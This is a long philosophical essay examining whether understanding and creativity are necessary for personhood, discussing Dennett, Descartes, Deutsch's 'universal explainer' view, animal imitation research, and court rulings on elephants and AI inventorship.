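# Are Understanding and Creativity Necessary for Personhood, and How Could They Be Tested in Animals and Machines?

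## What a person is, and what it means to call a capacity necessary

Personhood is the status of being a person, a being with the highest moral standing. Philosophers, judges and scientists disagree about who has that status and what qualifies a being for it. This disagreement arises in disputes over abortion, patients with severe brain damage, captive apes and elephants and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Many answers, especially in Western philosophy, tie the status to what a mind can do. On one such view, a person is a being that can understand and create, and anything that cannot do both is not a person.

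Understanding, roughly, is grasping how things depend on one another well enough to handle new cases. Creativity is producing something new and valuable in a way that the producer deserves credit for, though philosophers dispute whether credit is necessary. If personhood requires both capacities, a human being who can neither understand nor create is not a person, and a crow or a computer program that can do both meets at least two of the requirements. Much of the disagreement over this claim arises because "person" and "can" each have more than one sense.

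### Humans, persons and a "forensic term"

"Human" names a biological species, while "person" names a status that the word itself does not restrict to one species. People use the two words interchangeably because, so far, they apply to nearly the same individuals. In *Conditions of Personhood*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett regarded this overlap as particular to our time and place. We can imagine persons with an alien biology on another planet, and societies already withhold personhood, or important parts of it, from some human beings. His examples were infants, people with severe mental disabilities and people whom psychiatrists declare insane.

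Dennett also suspected that the word "person" covers two notions. He started from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who called it "a forensic term", meaning a term of the courtroom. For Locke, the word is used to assign actions and their merit to someone, so it fits only intelligent agents who are capable of a law and of happiness and misery. Dennett distinguished the metaphysical notion of an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent from the moral notion of an accountable agent who has both rights and responsibilities. He asked whether the two coincide or whether being a person in the metaphysical sense is only a precondition of being one in the moral sense.

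Dennett's test case was insanity. When a court declares a man insane, it stops holding him to account and strips him of most of his rights, yet the people around him go on dealing with him much as before. He seems to have lost moral personhood but kept metaphysical personhood. This suggests that the two are distinct, and Dennett saw every reason to accept that the metaphysical kind is necessary for the moral kind. By the end of the essay, he no longer thought they were cleanly separate. He called them "two different and unstable resting points on the same continuum", because the concept of a person is an ideal that actual beings only approximate, and any threshold for counting as a person is arbitrary.

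Dennett's moral notion of a person combines accountability with moral standing, but the two do not always go together. No court holds a three-year-old responsible for anything, but most people think that killing her is at least as grave as killing an adult. If "person" means a being with the highest moral standing, then a being might be a person without being accountable for its actions. The claim that understanding and creativity are necessary for personhood concerns standing in this sense. It infers how others may treat a being from facts about that being's mind, and a definition of "person" cannot justify that inference without further argument.

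The third sense is legal: a person is anything that the law allows to hold rights or duties. This includes companies, which can own land and sue their debtors without having any experiences.

Dennett also raised the possibility that "person" might be a free-floating honorific, like "chic", that belongs to anyone who can get others to apply it to them. In that case no capacity could be necessary for personhood, and the whole inquiry would be pointless. Anyone who argues that understanding is necessary, or that it isn't, has already assumed that "person" is more than an honorific.

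### Moral status without personhood

Personhood is the highest level of moral status, and a being can have moral status without being a person. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas slashing a painting wrongs its owner or the public who enjoyed it.

The usual ground for moral status of this kind is sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Things can go badly for any creature that feels pain, whatever anyone else wants or notices, whereas a painting has no point of view from which things could go badly. This doesn't require any understanding of how the world works, so a mouse that understood nothing and never had an idea would still have moral status if it could suffer.

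New York's highest court made much the same distinction in a 2022 ruling about an elephant. Judge DiFiore (2022) wrote in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* that animals are "sentient beings", and the law treats them as neither mere things nor persons. State law punishes cruelty to them, requires vets to report it, allows trusts for the care of pets and lets divorce courts consider a companion animal's best interests. Judge Wilson dissented and thought that sentience should carry more weight. He quoted the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for whom the question about animals was whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

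A verdict on personhood therefore doesn't by itself settle how we may treat a being. If understanding and creativity are necessary for personhood, and pigs have neither, then pigs are not persons. Whether anyone may keep them in crates is a separate question, and the answer depends mostly on what pigs feel.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Understanding is a necessary condition of personhood if nothing can be a person without it, and a sufficient condition if everything that understands is a person. One person who cannot understand would refute the claim that it is necessary, and one being that understands but is not a person would refute the claim that it is sufficient.

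People easily confuse necessary conditions with sufficient ones. Suppose a crow works out how an unfamiliar latch depends on a piece of string, and suppose that crows are not persons. This does not refute the claim that understanding is necessary for personhood, because the claim does not imply that everything that understands is a person. An AI system that understood nothing would not refute it either, unless there were independent reasons to think the system was a person. Tests on animals and machines can therefore show which beings meet the proposed condition, but to judge whether it is the right condition, we have to look for clear cases of persons who lack the capacity.

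The claim that understanding and creativity are both necessary for personhood is easier to refute than a claim about either one alone, because a person who lacks just one of them is a counterexample. Someone who understands every proof she is shown but has never had an original idea would be one, if such people exist. A criterial view, on which a being is a person if and only if it actually has certain listed properties, is even easier to refute, because critics can look for a person who lacks one of the properties or a being that has them all but is not a person. Dennett more cautiously defended six conditions, including rationality and language, as each necessary on some interpretation, but declined to call them jointly sufficient.

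A capacity is necessary for personhood only if every possible person would have it, including persons unlike any we have met. Everyone we have met was born on Earth, but being born on Earth isn't necessary for being a person. So even if everyone we have met could understand things, that wouldn't show that understanding is necessary. This is why philosophers in this area so often discuss imaginary Martians.

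In practice, a counterexample rarely settles the matter, because it works only if both sides agree that the being in question is a person, and a determined defender of the claim can always deny that. Shown a newborn who cannot explain anything, the defender may reply that newborns are not persons. The reply is consistent, but many people find it monstrous. The counterexample therefore shows what a defender has to accept to keep the claim. Understanding and creativity also come in degrees, so calling them "necessary" means little until someone says how much is necessary, and Dennett's worry about arbitrary pass marks applies again here.

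### Capacity, exercise and potential

The other way to dodge a counterexample is to reinterpret "can". An adult in deep sleep is not understanding or creating anything, but nobody thinks she has stopped being a person. A sensible version of the claim therefore has to require only the capacity for understanding and creativity, meaning what a being can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it is doing it now. The sleeper has this capacity because she will use it once woken, without having to develop anything first.

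A newborn, by contrast, cannot yet explain why ice floats or invent a joke under any circumstances. It has the potential to do these things, meaning that it will normally acquire the capacity after some years of growing up among other people. Newborns do already learn, and some of that learning might count as understanding if the threshold is low enough, but creativity is much harder to find in them. An embryo in its first weeks has only potential, and that potential is more remote because the embryo does not yet have a working brain.

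The choice of reading decides who is in:

- If personhood requires exercise, sleepers drop out.
- If it requires capacity, sleepers stay and newborns probably go.
- If potential is enough, newborns come back, and on the face of it embryos come with them.

Someone who thinks that newborns are persons and early embryos are not needs a reason beyond potential. Sentience is an obvious candidate, but then sentience distinguishes the two cases, rather than understanding and creativity as the claim intended. Having the potential to gain a status also does not usually confer that status. A medical student, for example, is a potential doctor but may not write prescriptions. Those who base personhood on potential have to explain why personhood is an exception.

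### What courts decide when they decide who is a person

Court rulings on who is a person don't settle what a person is. Two sets of American cases show why, one about elephants and one about AI systems.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, a non-profit that seeks legal rights for animals, has petitioned courts in many US states on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants. It relies on habeas corpus, a procedure by which a court can order the release of someone held unlawfully. The 2022 New York case concerned Happy, an Asian elephant who had by then spent 45 years at the Bronx Zoo. The Project wanted a court to recognise her as a legal person and order her moved to a sanctuary.

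In sworn statements, experts credited elephants with self-awareness, long-term memory, intentional communication, problem-solving and empathy. DiFiore called this "essentially undisputed", but it did not change the outcome. She wrote for the majority that a species' autonomy, intelligence and emotion were "not a determinative factor", since the writ protects human beings "because they are humans". Wilson seemed to have some test of functional intelligence in mind, and DiFiore objected that courts could never apply such a test to people.

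She also argued, in terms that recall Locke's forensic sense of "person", that legal personhood often goes with the ability to bear legal responsibilities, which animals lack. But she was comparing species, and humans qualified because their species can accept duties. On that reasoning, an infant who cannot accept duties qualifies because other humans can. Wilson answered that the majority had confused those who can confer rights with those who can hold them. He also thought it irrelevant whether Happy was a "person", because courts had once used the same writ to free enslaved people whom the law classed as property.

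Colorado's judges had even less need to think about minds. *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), a Colorado Supreme Court case, concerned five elderly African elephants. Written evidence from seven animal biologists included statements that elephants have nearly as many cortical neurons as humans, are aware of death and use as many as forty-seven types of call. The zoo vigorously disputed the petition's factual claims, but no court had to settle the dispute, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the petitioner's allegations as true. The trial judge did so, accepted that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary, and dismissed the case.

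In January 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court affirmed without dissent. Colorado's habeas statute applies to "any person", and the justices read that as excluding animals "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated they may be". They rejected the idea that protection depends on passing a test of autonomy. They also cited the general definition of "person" in Colorado law, which includes corporations, trusts and partnerships, so being a person in that sense does not depend on mental capacities. As of that ruling, every habeas petition from the Project had failed, and no US court had recognised the legal personhood of a non-human species. The court later denied a rehearing.

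Both courts proceeded as though the experts were broadly right about elephant minds and still ruled against the elephants, so the rulings are not evidence that elephants lack understanding.

The pattern was similar with machines, where the capacity at issue was creativity. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, builds AI systems and has tried to have the law recognise them as the originators of what they produce. He filed two patent applications that named one system, DABUS, as the sole inventor, and the patent office refused them. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, upheld the refusal because it read "inventor" in the Patent Act to mean a natural person, according to the case summary in Justia's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The judges granted that the case might seem to call for an abstract inquiry into the nature of invention (Borel, 2022, *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit,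 Thaler v. Vidal*). They declined to conduct one, writing that they had no need to ponder "these metaphysical matters" because their task began and ended with the statute's definition (quoted in IPBiz, 2022).

Thaler also applied to register copyright in a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", listing a system called the Creativity Machine as its author. The Copyright Office accepted his statement that the machine had made the picture autonomously, and so refused the application. Three judges of the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). They pointed out that the Copyright Act is written for authors who have lifespans, heirs, signatures, domiciles and intentions. When discussing intentions, they remarked that machines "lack minds". This was the closest they came to a view on machine psychology, and they cited no evidence for it.

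The same opinion shows how one counterexample can disprove a claim that something is necessary. The judges first reasoned that an entity unable to own property cannot be an author under the Act. They later acknowledged that married women in the nineteenth century wrote books eligible for copyright while the law forbade them to own the copyrights, so owning property had not always been a requirement. They finally relied on the Act as a whole, which they read as making humanity "a necessary condition for authorship". A legislature can create such a condition through a statute's wording, and can repeal it. The D.C. Circuit said that if people one day build creative non-humans that respond to economic incentives, Congress and the Copyright Office can address them then.

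Both Thaler rulings stand. The Supreme Court declined to review the patent decision (JD Supra, *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection*), and on 2 March 2026 it turned down the copyright appeal without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Court remains free to take up the human-authorship requirement in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026). Because Thaler named no human author or inventor, his cases also left open how much a person has to contribute to a work made with AI before the law will protect it.

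## The argument that persons are beings that create explanations

The idea that understanding separates people from animals and machines is much older than computers. In 1637 the French philosopher René Descartes proposed two tests for telling a real human being from a machine built to look and move like one. He justified the second by arguing that human reason works in every kind of situation. The physicist David Deutsch appeals to a similar universality when he argues that people are beings that create explanations.

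### Descartes's two tests and Ibn Sina's universals

Descartes granted that a machine might utter words, even words that fitted what someone was doing to it. For example, it might ask what you want when you touch it in one place and cry out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that varied its words enough "to respond to the meaning of all that might be said in its presence", which he said even the dullest human being can do (Massey's translation, given in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*).

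Descartes's other test concerns action. He thought a machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it was not acting from understanding. He argued that reason is a "universal instrument", useful in all situations, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, and that no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements to cope with every situation in life. He drew the same conclusion about animals. Some outdo us at particular tasks, but he argued that if this showed they had minds, they would outdo us at everything, and they do badly at much else. He compared them to a clock, which measures time better than we do without having a mind.

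Commentators have usually read Descartes as holding that passing his tests proves reason and failing them disproves it. Lex Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, argues that Descartes meant the tests only to expose a lack of reason. On Newman's reading, Descartes accepted that a complex enough machine, at least one made by God, could imitate any human behaviour, so passing the tests could never prove reason.

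Newman illustrates such an exposure with a wasp, *Sphex*, that stores paralysed crickets as food for its young. The wasp drags a cricket to the edge of its burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. An animal that was reasoning about its goal would surely have pulled the cricket straight in at some point. Newman concludes only that this behaviour isn't reasoned, not that the wasp has no reason at all.

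This reading makes the tests weaker and easier to defend. A chatbot that responds sensibly to whatever anyone says has not failed the language test, but that doesn't prove it reasons. Descartes was also asking which beings have a rational soul, and he offered no separate argument here about how we ought to treat them.

Some six centuries earlier, the Islamic philosopher Ibn Sina (980–1037) had distinguished humans from animals by the ability to reason from universals. On his account, humans extract what the members of a kind have in common and apply the resulting concept to new cases. Scientific American's *What Philosopher Ibn Sina Can Teach Us about AI* retells his example of a sheep that sees a wolf. The sheep and a person in its place would both run, but the sheep responds to the particular wolf it sees, while the person reasons that wolves are dangerous, that this animal is a wolf, and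 that it is time to run.

The article's author, a doctoral candidate in the philosophy of science, proposes this as a testable standard of personhood. It resembles what linguists call systematic compositional generalisation, the ability to apply general rules to new combinations of familiar parts. The article's main example of AI's failure to generalise is that computers can't read the warped letters in CAPTCHA puzzles. Programs have read such letters for years, but the standard doesn't depend on this example.

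Still, a general rule is not yet an explanation, which for Deutsch must account for why something happens. If you know only that wolves are dangerous, you know to run, but not why wolves attack or when one might leave you alone.

### Deutsch's argument in steps

Deutsch works at Oxford and founded the theory of quantum computation. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories are bold guesses, which evidence can test but cannot supply. In an essay from 2019, Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, starts from the way our remote ancestors learned from their elders to make clothes and campfires. His argument runs roughly as follows:

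1. To copy a complex new behaviour, a learner has to guess what its parts are for.
2. Most guesses are wrong at first, so the learner also needs a way to criticise and correct them.
3. Conjecture and criticism of this kind are creativity, and they produce understanding, which Deutsch also calls explanatory knowledge.
4. Anything that creates explanatory knowledge, whether biological or artificial, must do so in fundamentally this way.
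5. To make sense of any such being, we therefore need concepts that we have so far applied to humans, such as culture, creativity, disobedience and morality.
6. So all such beings are people.

He concludes that no living ape qualifies. Apes copy one another using inborn tricks that work only for fairly simple behaviours. He had written much the same in a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, which io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* quotes at length. He wrote that gorillas pick up useful behaviours from each other "without ever understanding what they are for".

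Existing AI programs don't qualify as persons either. Deutsch argues that every improvement in chess engines since Alan Turing's design of 1948 has come from narrowing the program's search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), Deutsch's term for a machine that thinks in the sense just described, could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. So progress in AI is not progress towards AGI, he said in a talk summarised in Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*. Giving humiliating tasks to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, may be weird, but it does no harm to the program.

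An AGI, by contrast, would be a person with full "human" rights. Deutsch thinks that designing one so that it had to play chess would be as wrong as bringing up a child in a way that left them mentally unable to decide how to live. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch doubts any fixed test could identify such a being, but that he would accept a future model as an AGI if it solved quantum gravity and explained why it had picked that problem.

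Others have since applied the criterion to large language models. *Why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these models are not persons because they remix what exists and invent no explanations. If they do invent explanations, they would be persons by the same criterion.

### Whether copying requires understanding

Deutsch needs the evidence on imitation to show that apes copy without understanding and that nobody could copy a complex new behaviour that way. The paper he cites, by the primatologist Richard Byrne, supports the first claim much better than the second.

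Byrne studied mountain gorillas, which prepare nettles and other awkward plants in several organised stages. In "Imitation as Behaviour Parsing" (2003), he proposed that an ape that watches a skilled neighbour many times can pick up which movements recur, in what order and with what results. It can then put together a similar routine without knowing what the neighbour intends or why the method works. Byrne suggested that elaborate new skills could spread this way. If he is right, apes can copy some complex behaviour without understanding it, and premise 1 is too strong.

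Deutsch answers that behaviour copied in this way is "drastically limited in complexity". That may be true, but premise 1 then depends on where the limit lies. He would have to show that making a fire is beyond the limit and that preparing nettles is within it.

Later experiments blur the contrast between apes and humans. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees how to get food out of a puzzle box, using both useful and useless actions. The chimpanzees copied both kinds when the box was opaque, but tended to leave out the useless ones when it was transparent and they could see which actions did nothing. Children of three and four copied the useless actions either way. The apes seem to have had some grasp of what the actions were for. Deutsch could reply that the children had guessed at a purpose for the useless actions, perhaps that this is how one is supposed to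 open the box. Even so, a learner who copies that faithfully can pass on a technique without understanding how it works, so prehistoric campfires are weaker evidence of understanding than he takes them to be.

In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary had learned a skill they had failed to invent. To get peanuts, they had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and close the drawer. None of them managed it in three months, but after the researchers trained a demonstrator in each group, 14 others learned it. The study doesn't settle whether they copied the movements or learned from the results, and the task is much simpler than tailoring. But the finding makes it harder to defend Deutsch's claim that no ape can imitate novel complex behaviour.

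Dwarkesh Patel put a similar objection to Deutsch in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 podcast interview. He described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps on a door handle, without having seen another cat do so. This looks like a conjecture followed by a test. Deutsch replied that animals inherit sophisticated programs that can cope with new surroundings, as when a wolf chases a rabbit through a wood it has never seen. The wolf isn't creating anything, because the same program would lead the next wolf to do the same in the same circumstances. Patel found it hard to imagine the ancestral setting in which cats acquired knowledge that would open doors.

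The part of the reply about the next wolf does not work. In the 2019 essay, Deutsch allows that an AGI could be a deterministic program. Two copies in identical circumstances would then do identical things, and he would still call both people. His better point is that animals have a limited range of abilities. He says the cat can open the door but can't tell a story about it, and a dog caught in a bush shakes itself but never tries a move that temporarily makes things worse. This is Descartes's method of looking for telling failures, but Deutsch offered no experiments showing that dogs fail this way.

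Even if premise 1 were false, the rest of the argument could hold. Deutsch would lose his evidence that early humans understood what they copied, and some of his case against apes, but it could still be true that whatever creates explanations is a person.

### Whether creativity is a kind of search

Premise 2 is hard to dispute. The disputed step is the claim in premise 3 that only creativity can supply the guesses. Deutsch contrasts it with Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The rule sets the new probability of a hypothesis H, given evidence E, as

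P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H) is the probability of H before the evidence came in. Someone who has never thought of H has no P(H) to put into the formula, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. The rule can choose between ideas already on the list, but it cannot add one.

One way around this is to put every hypothesis on the list at the outset. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that gives a starting probability to every computer program that might have produced its data, so it never needs a new guess. But no computer can carry out the whole calculation. Any real learner can examine only a tiny part of the list, and choosing that part is close to what Deutsch means by creativity.

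A commenter in *Creative blocks*, a LessWrong discussion of the *Aeon* essay, argued that creativity must use some form of search and cited the "no free lunch" theorem. According to this theorem, no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. On this view, if people are good at finding explanations, it is because something guides their search in ways that suit the problems they actually meet.

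Deutsch accepts that a person's quest for understanding is a search through a space of ideas too large to cover exhaustively. He denies only that the search has a fixed objective. A chess engine's goal remains checkmate however well it plays, whereas a person invents new objectives during the search and criticises those too. A critic can answer that some procedure must govern how a person revises objectives, and that this procedure is also a search.

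I don't think much depends on the word "search" here, because a search without a fixed objective isn't enough to make a person. Natural selection has no goal, and Deutsch credits it with putting "a vast amount of knowledge" into wolf genes, but nobody thinks it is a person. He needs a process that produces explanations, and people disagree about whether anyone can build one with known methods. The *Aeon* essay, as *Creative blocks* quotes it, held that the distinctive ability of human brains "cannot be specified" the way other attributes of programs can.

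The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied that the real obstacles to AGI "have nothing to do with Popperian philosophy". ArnoldIT's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) quotes this line but credits it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is somewhere between Goertzel's and the one Goertzel was answering. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, Hassabis holds that today's AI can't form a genuinely new concept, but he describes imagination as "a type of simulation".

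Premise 4, that every thinking being must work by conjecture and criticism, is partly true by definition, because Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanatory knowledge. The substantial part is Popper's argument that no set of observations logically implies a theory that goes beyond them, so the extra content has to come from whoever proposes the theory. This is a good reason to expect every explainer to guess and check in some very general sense, but it gives little reason to expect them all to have much the same psychology, as premise 5 requires. For example, a solitary explainer would have no culture, and one that criticised its theories ruthlessly might have no inclination to disobey anybody.

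### Universal computers and universal explainers

*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes Deutsch's further claim that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". A universal explainer can, in principle, come to understand anything that any other being can. If this is right, it would answer Dennett's worry that every threshold for personhood is arbitrary. Universality would be a natural place to draw the line, because a being either has it or lacks it.

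Deutsch bases part of the case on computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. He takes the human brain to be a universal computer, so it could compute whatever an alien or an AGI computes when it thinks. Technology could make up any shortfall in speed or storage, so the gap between an AGI and us could not be like the gap between us and ants.

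But an ordinary laptop is also universal in this sense, apart from the limits on its time and memory, and it explains nothing. Deutsch guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired its neurons. So the difference between people and apes has to lie in the program rather than in the universality of the hardware, and a universal computer may be running a program that never produces an explanation. Carrying out a computation is also not the same as understanding it, since a clerk could work through every step of a proof-finding program by hand without understanding the proof.

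Deutsch argues differently about the program itself. The astronomer Martin Rees suggests that some truths may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that nobody has given a good explanation of why any particular concept should be out of reach. When Patel asked what could falsify the related claim that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch said that no experiment could, since the claim is philosophical. He added that a supposed limit with no explanation could be applied to anything. This is a fair reason not to assume that we have limits, but we might have some that we cannot explain or even describe.

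*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a critical blog post, objects that Deutsch confuses universality in theory with performance in practice. Real machines have finite memory and speed, so two universal computers can differ enormously in what they can do. Deutsch answers that humans could augment themselves with extra hardware. This answer creates a problem if universality is to define persons. A being that needs new hardware or a new program before it can understand something has the potential to understand it, but an ape that someone could reprogram also has potential of a kind. Deutsch needs a reason to count the human's upgrade and exclude the ape's. He could say that the human already runs the right program, but then he would be relying on the program rather than on universal computation.

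Patel's own objection was about ordinary adults. By his figures, between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could. He argued that a deficit that common must lie in the mind's "software", meaning what people have learned and want to learn, and he blamed hardware only in cases such as severe brain damage. He compared the low scorers to his colleague Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

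Patel then cited identical twins who were adopted at birth by different families, and said their IQ scores had a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that researchers might have missed some cause, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. The twin data don't show that anyone lacks the capacity to explain, since people can differ in ability and all be explainers. But if a defender of Deutsch's view can attribute any failure to culture, motivation or an unknown influence, it is very hard to discover that a human being is not a universal explainer.

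Another critic, in *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, proposes that the real break is between systems whose organisation regenerates the conditions for their own persistence, such as cells, and systems whose organisation doesn't, such as clocks. Hall replied that he had never said that only humans are universal explainers. The critic's proposal gives a sharp boundary, but it puts bacteria on the same side as people. To get from a cell to everything that Hall ascribes to explainers, the critic adds "sufficient complexity", which again raises the question of how much is sufficient.

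### Why prehistoric humans were "barely people"

Deutsch's 2019 essay claims that for most of our species' history our ancestors were "barely people", which he attributes to their cultures rather than their brains. He argues that if the benefits of innovation had driven the evolution of the human brain, rapid progress would have followed as soon as thinkers existed, but almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. He infers that creativity evolved because it enabled people to acquire and preserve their elders' knowledge. In his account, cultures that passed themselves on faithfully had to suppress new ideas, and they did so by training children until they were unable to deviate, so that as adults they had "in effect been reduced to AIs".

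Much of this is conjecture. Small, scattered populations might also explain slow progress, as the science writer Matt Ridley has argued. Deutsch answers that population has never been the largest factor, and cites ancient Athens. The archaeological record is also lopsided because it preserves stone tools but not songs. In the interview with Patel, Deutsch described telling a scary story around a campfire as a typical creative act. If prehistoric people told such stories, as seems very likely, they were creative by his own standard.

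If he is right about the history, these people did not innovate as adults, but they still used creativity as children, since on his account they could not have learned a language without it. "Creativity" in his argument therefore includes working out for yourself what everyone around you already knows. A child who guesses the purpose of a groove in a piece of wood has created something, although it is new only to the child. Requiring ideas that are new to the world would be a much stricter test, and most people alive today might fail it.

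The phrase "barely people" also raises the question of whether a person must use the capacity to innovate or only have it. If a person must actually innovate, then prehistoric adults were not persons, and killing one of them was a lesser wrong than murder. Deutsch plainly doesn't intend this, because he describes their upbringing as a relentless oppression, comparable with slavery and worse, which makes sense only if its victims were people whose minds it damaged. So he has to say that having the capacity is enough. Prehistoric adults were then full persons with terrible lives, and "barely people" describes what became of them. But he also says that the training left them psychologically unable to deviate from tradition, and it isn't obvious whether someone in that condition still has the capacity, as a sleeper does, or has lost it and keeps only the potential to regain it.

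### From thinking to moral standing

If the numbered argument works, it shows that creating explanations is sufficient for personhood. The claim that only beings that create explanations are persons needs separate support, and Deutsch relies on it when he concludes that Siri has no rights because it cannot think.

Deutsch also shifts from an explanatory to a moral use of the word "people". He introduces it because we need the same concepts to understand any thinking being, but a few pages later he describes people as entitled to rights and capable of being enslaved. An account of how knowledge grows doesn't establish whom it is wrong to kill. Someone could agree that only explainers think, in Deutsch's sense of "think", and still believe that a gorilla has the same claim to life as a human being.

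Deutsch's remarks about slavery suggest a premise that would partly support the conclusion that only explainers have the highest standing. A being that forms and revises its own aims can be wronged by anyone who imposes aims on it, but a chess engine can't be wronged this way because it has no aims of its own. I find this persuasive, and it explains why an AGI would have a claim to freedom of thought and Siri doesn't. But a being that can't be wronged in this way may still be wronged in others, such as by being hurt or losing its companions. To reach the full conclusion, Deutsch would have to show that freedom to choose one's aims outranks everything else that can matter to a being.

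He might appeal to responsibility instead. An AGI could keep promises and obey laws because it saw the point of them, and a court could fine it if it broke them. These are marks of a person in Locke's forensic sense, and they show why an AGI could have duties. But moral standing doesn't require duties, since a young child has full moral standing without any.

The boldest way to close the gap would be to claim that only beings that create explanations can suffer. Animals that cannot explain anything would then feel no pain, and explainers would be the only beings that mattered at all, not just the only persons. In the *Aeon* essay, as io9 quotes it, Deutsch accepted that many animals are conscious in the sense of having something to lose under a general anaesthetic, but he described the nature of subjective sensations as a problem "intimately connected" with that of AGI. A connection between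 two unsolved problems is not nearly enough to support the claim, which would require evidence that a dog with a broken leg feels nothing.

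## Other proposed conditions, and whether they involve understanding or creativity

Deutsch is unusual in making creativity a condition of personhood. Most philosophers who have proposed conditions name something else, such as self-awareness or the ability to take other people's minds into account. Nearly all of these accounts require some understanding, usually of oneself or of other minds rather than of how the world works, but almost none require anything people would ordinarily call creative.

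### Thinking of oneself as lasting through time

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) quotes Locke's definition of a person as a thinking, intelligent being with reason and reflection that "can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing in different times and places". Locke thought being human was a separate matter. He retold a traveller's story about a parrot in Brazil that answered questions sensibly, and argued that such a bird would be rational without being a man.

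To meet Locke's definition, a being has to understand that it is the same being that acted yesterday. This understanding also makes "person" useful as a legal term, since there is little point in punishing someone who cannot recognise the deed as their own. Locke's definition doesn't require creativity, because someone who never had an original thought could still remember their past and worry about their future.

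In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), the philosopher Michael Tooley made a similar idea a condition of the right to life. He used "person" to mean anything with a serious moral right to life, and argued that an organism has this right only if it has the concept of a self that continues through its experiences and believes that it is such a self. In *Self-Consciousness and Personhood*, the moral theologian Robert Barry lists a further requirement, the ability to desire to live, and Tooley's argument depends on it.

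Tooley argues that rights put other people under obligations, but that those obligations depend on what the holder wants. If a man asks a friend to smash his vase, the friend doesn't violate his right to it by smashing it. So to have a right to something, a being must at least be capable of desiring it. A right to life protects one's continued existence as a subject of experiences, and no being can desire that without having the concept of such a subject.

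A newborn kitten can want a pain to stop, so it may have a right not to be tortured. But Tooley thought it had no serious right to life, though adult cats, dogs and polar bears might have one. A machine that searches for a socket when its battery runs low has no rights, because desire in Tooley's sense requires consciousness.

Unlike Deutsch's argument, this one gives a reason why a particular kind of understanding should affect how others may treat a being. Its weak point is the claim that rights protect only what their holders can want. A baby cannot want an inheritance, because it has no idea what one is, but most people think a baby can have a right to one. Even if Tooley is right, he requires only a narrow kind of understanding. An animal that understood its own future would qualify even if it could not understand levers or string and had never invented anything.

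### Wanting different desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based personhood on the will. In his view, animals want things, but people also want to have, or not to have, certain desires. Someone addicted to heroin may want the drug but also want a different desire to determine what they do. Frankfurt called wanting a particular desire to lead to action a second-order volition, and he thought that having such volitions was "essential to being a person" (quoted by Dennett). Wanting to have a desire isn't enough. For example, a curious person might want to crave heroin to know what the craving is like, without wanting to act on it.

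Frankfurt called a being with desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". He counted all non-human animals as wantons, along with small children and some people with mental disabilities. He allowed that a wanton might reason very well about how to get what it wants without caring which of its desires prevails. A brilliant engineer of this sort could understand bridges thoroughly and still not be a person on this view. Frankfurt therefore requires an understanding of one's own motives, which a good grasp of the outside world cannot replace.

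Of the older accounts, Frankfurt's comes closest to requiring creativity, because wanting to change one's desires sounds a little like inventing new aims, which Deutsch thinks a person does and a chess engine doesn't. But Frankfurt only requires that a person be able to form second-order volitions, not that they succeed in acting on them or that the volitions be original. An addict who wishes he could stop but never does is fully a person, even though many other addicts have had the same wish.

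### Warren's list for a space traveller

In an essay on abortion, the philosopher Mary Anne Warren imagined a space traveller who lands on an unknown planet and has to decide whether the creatures there are people or a possible source of food. Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, suggested that he look for five traits:

- consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain;
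- reasoning, which she defined as the developed capacity to solve "new and relatively complex problems";
- self-motivated activity, which neither genes nor outside forces directly control;
- the capacity to communicate, by whatever means, on indefinitely many topics;
- a concept of oneself, as an individual or as a member of a group.

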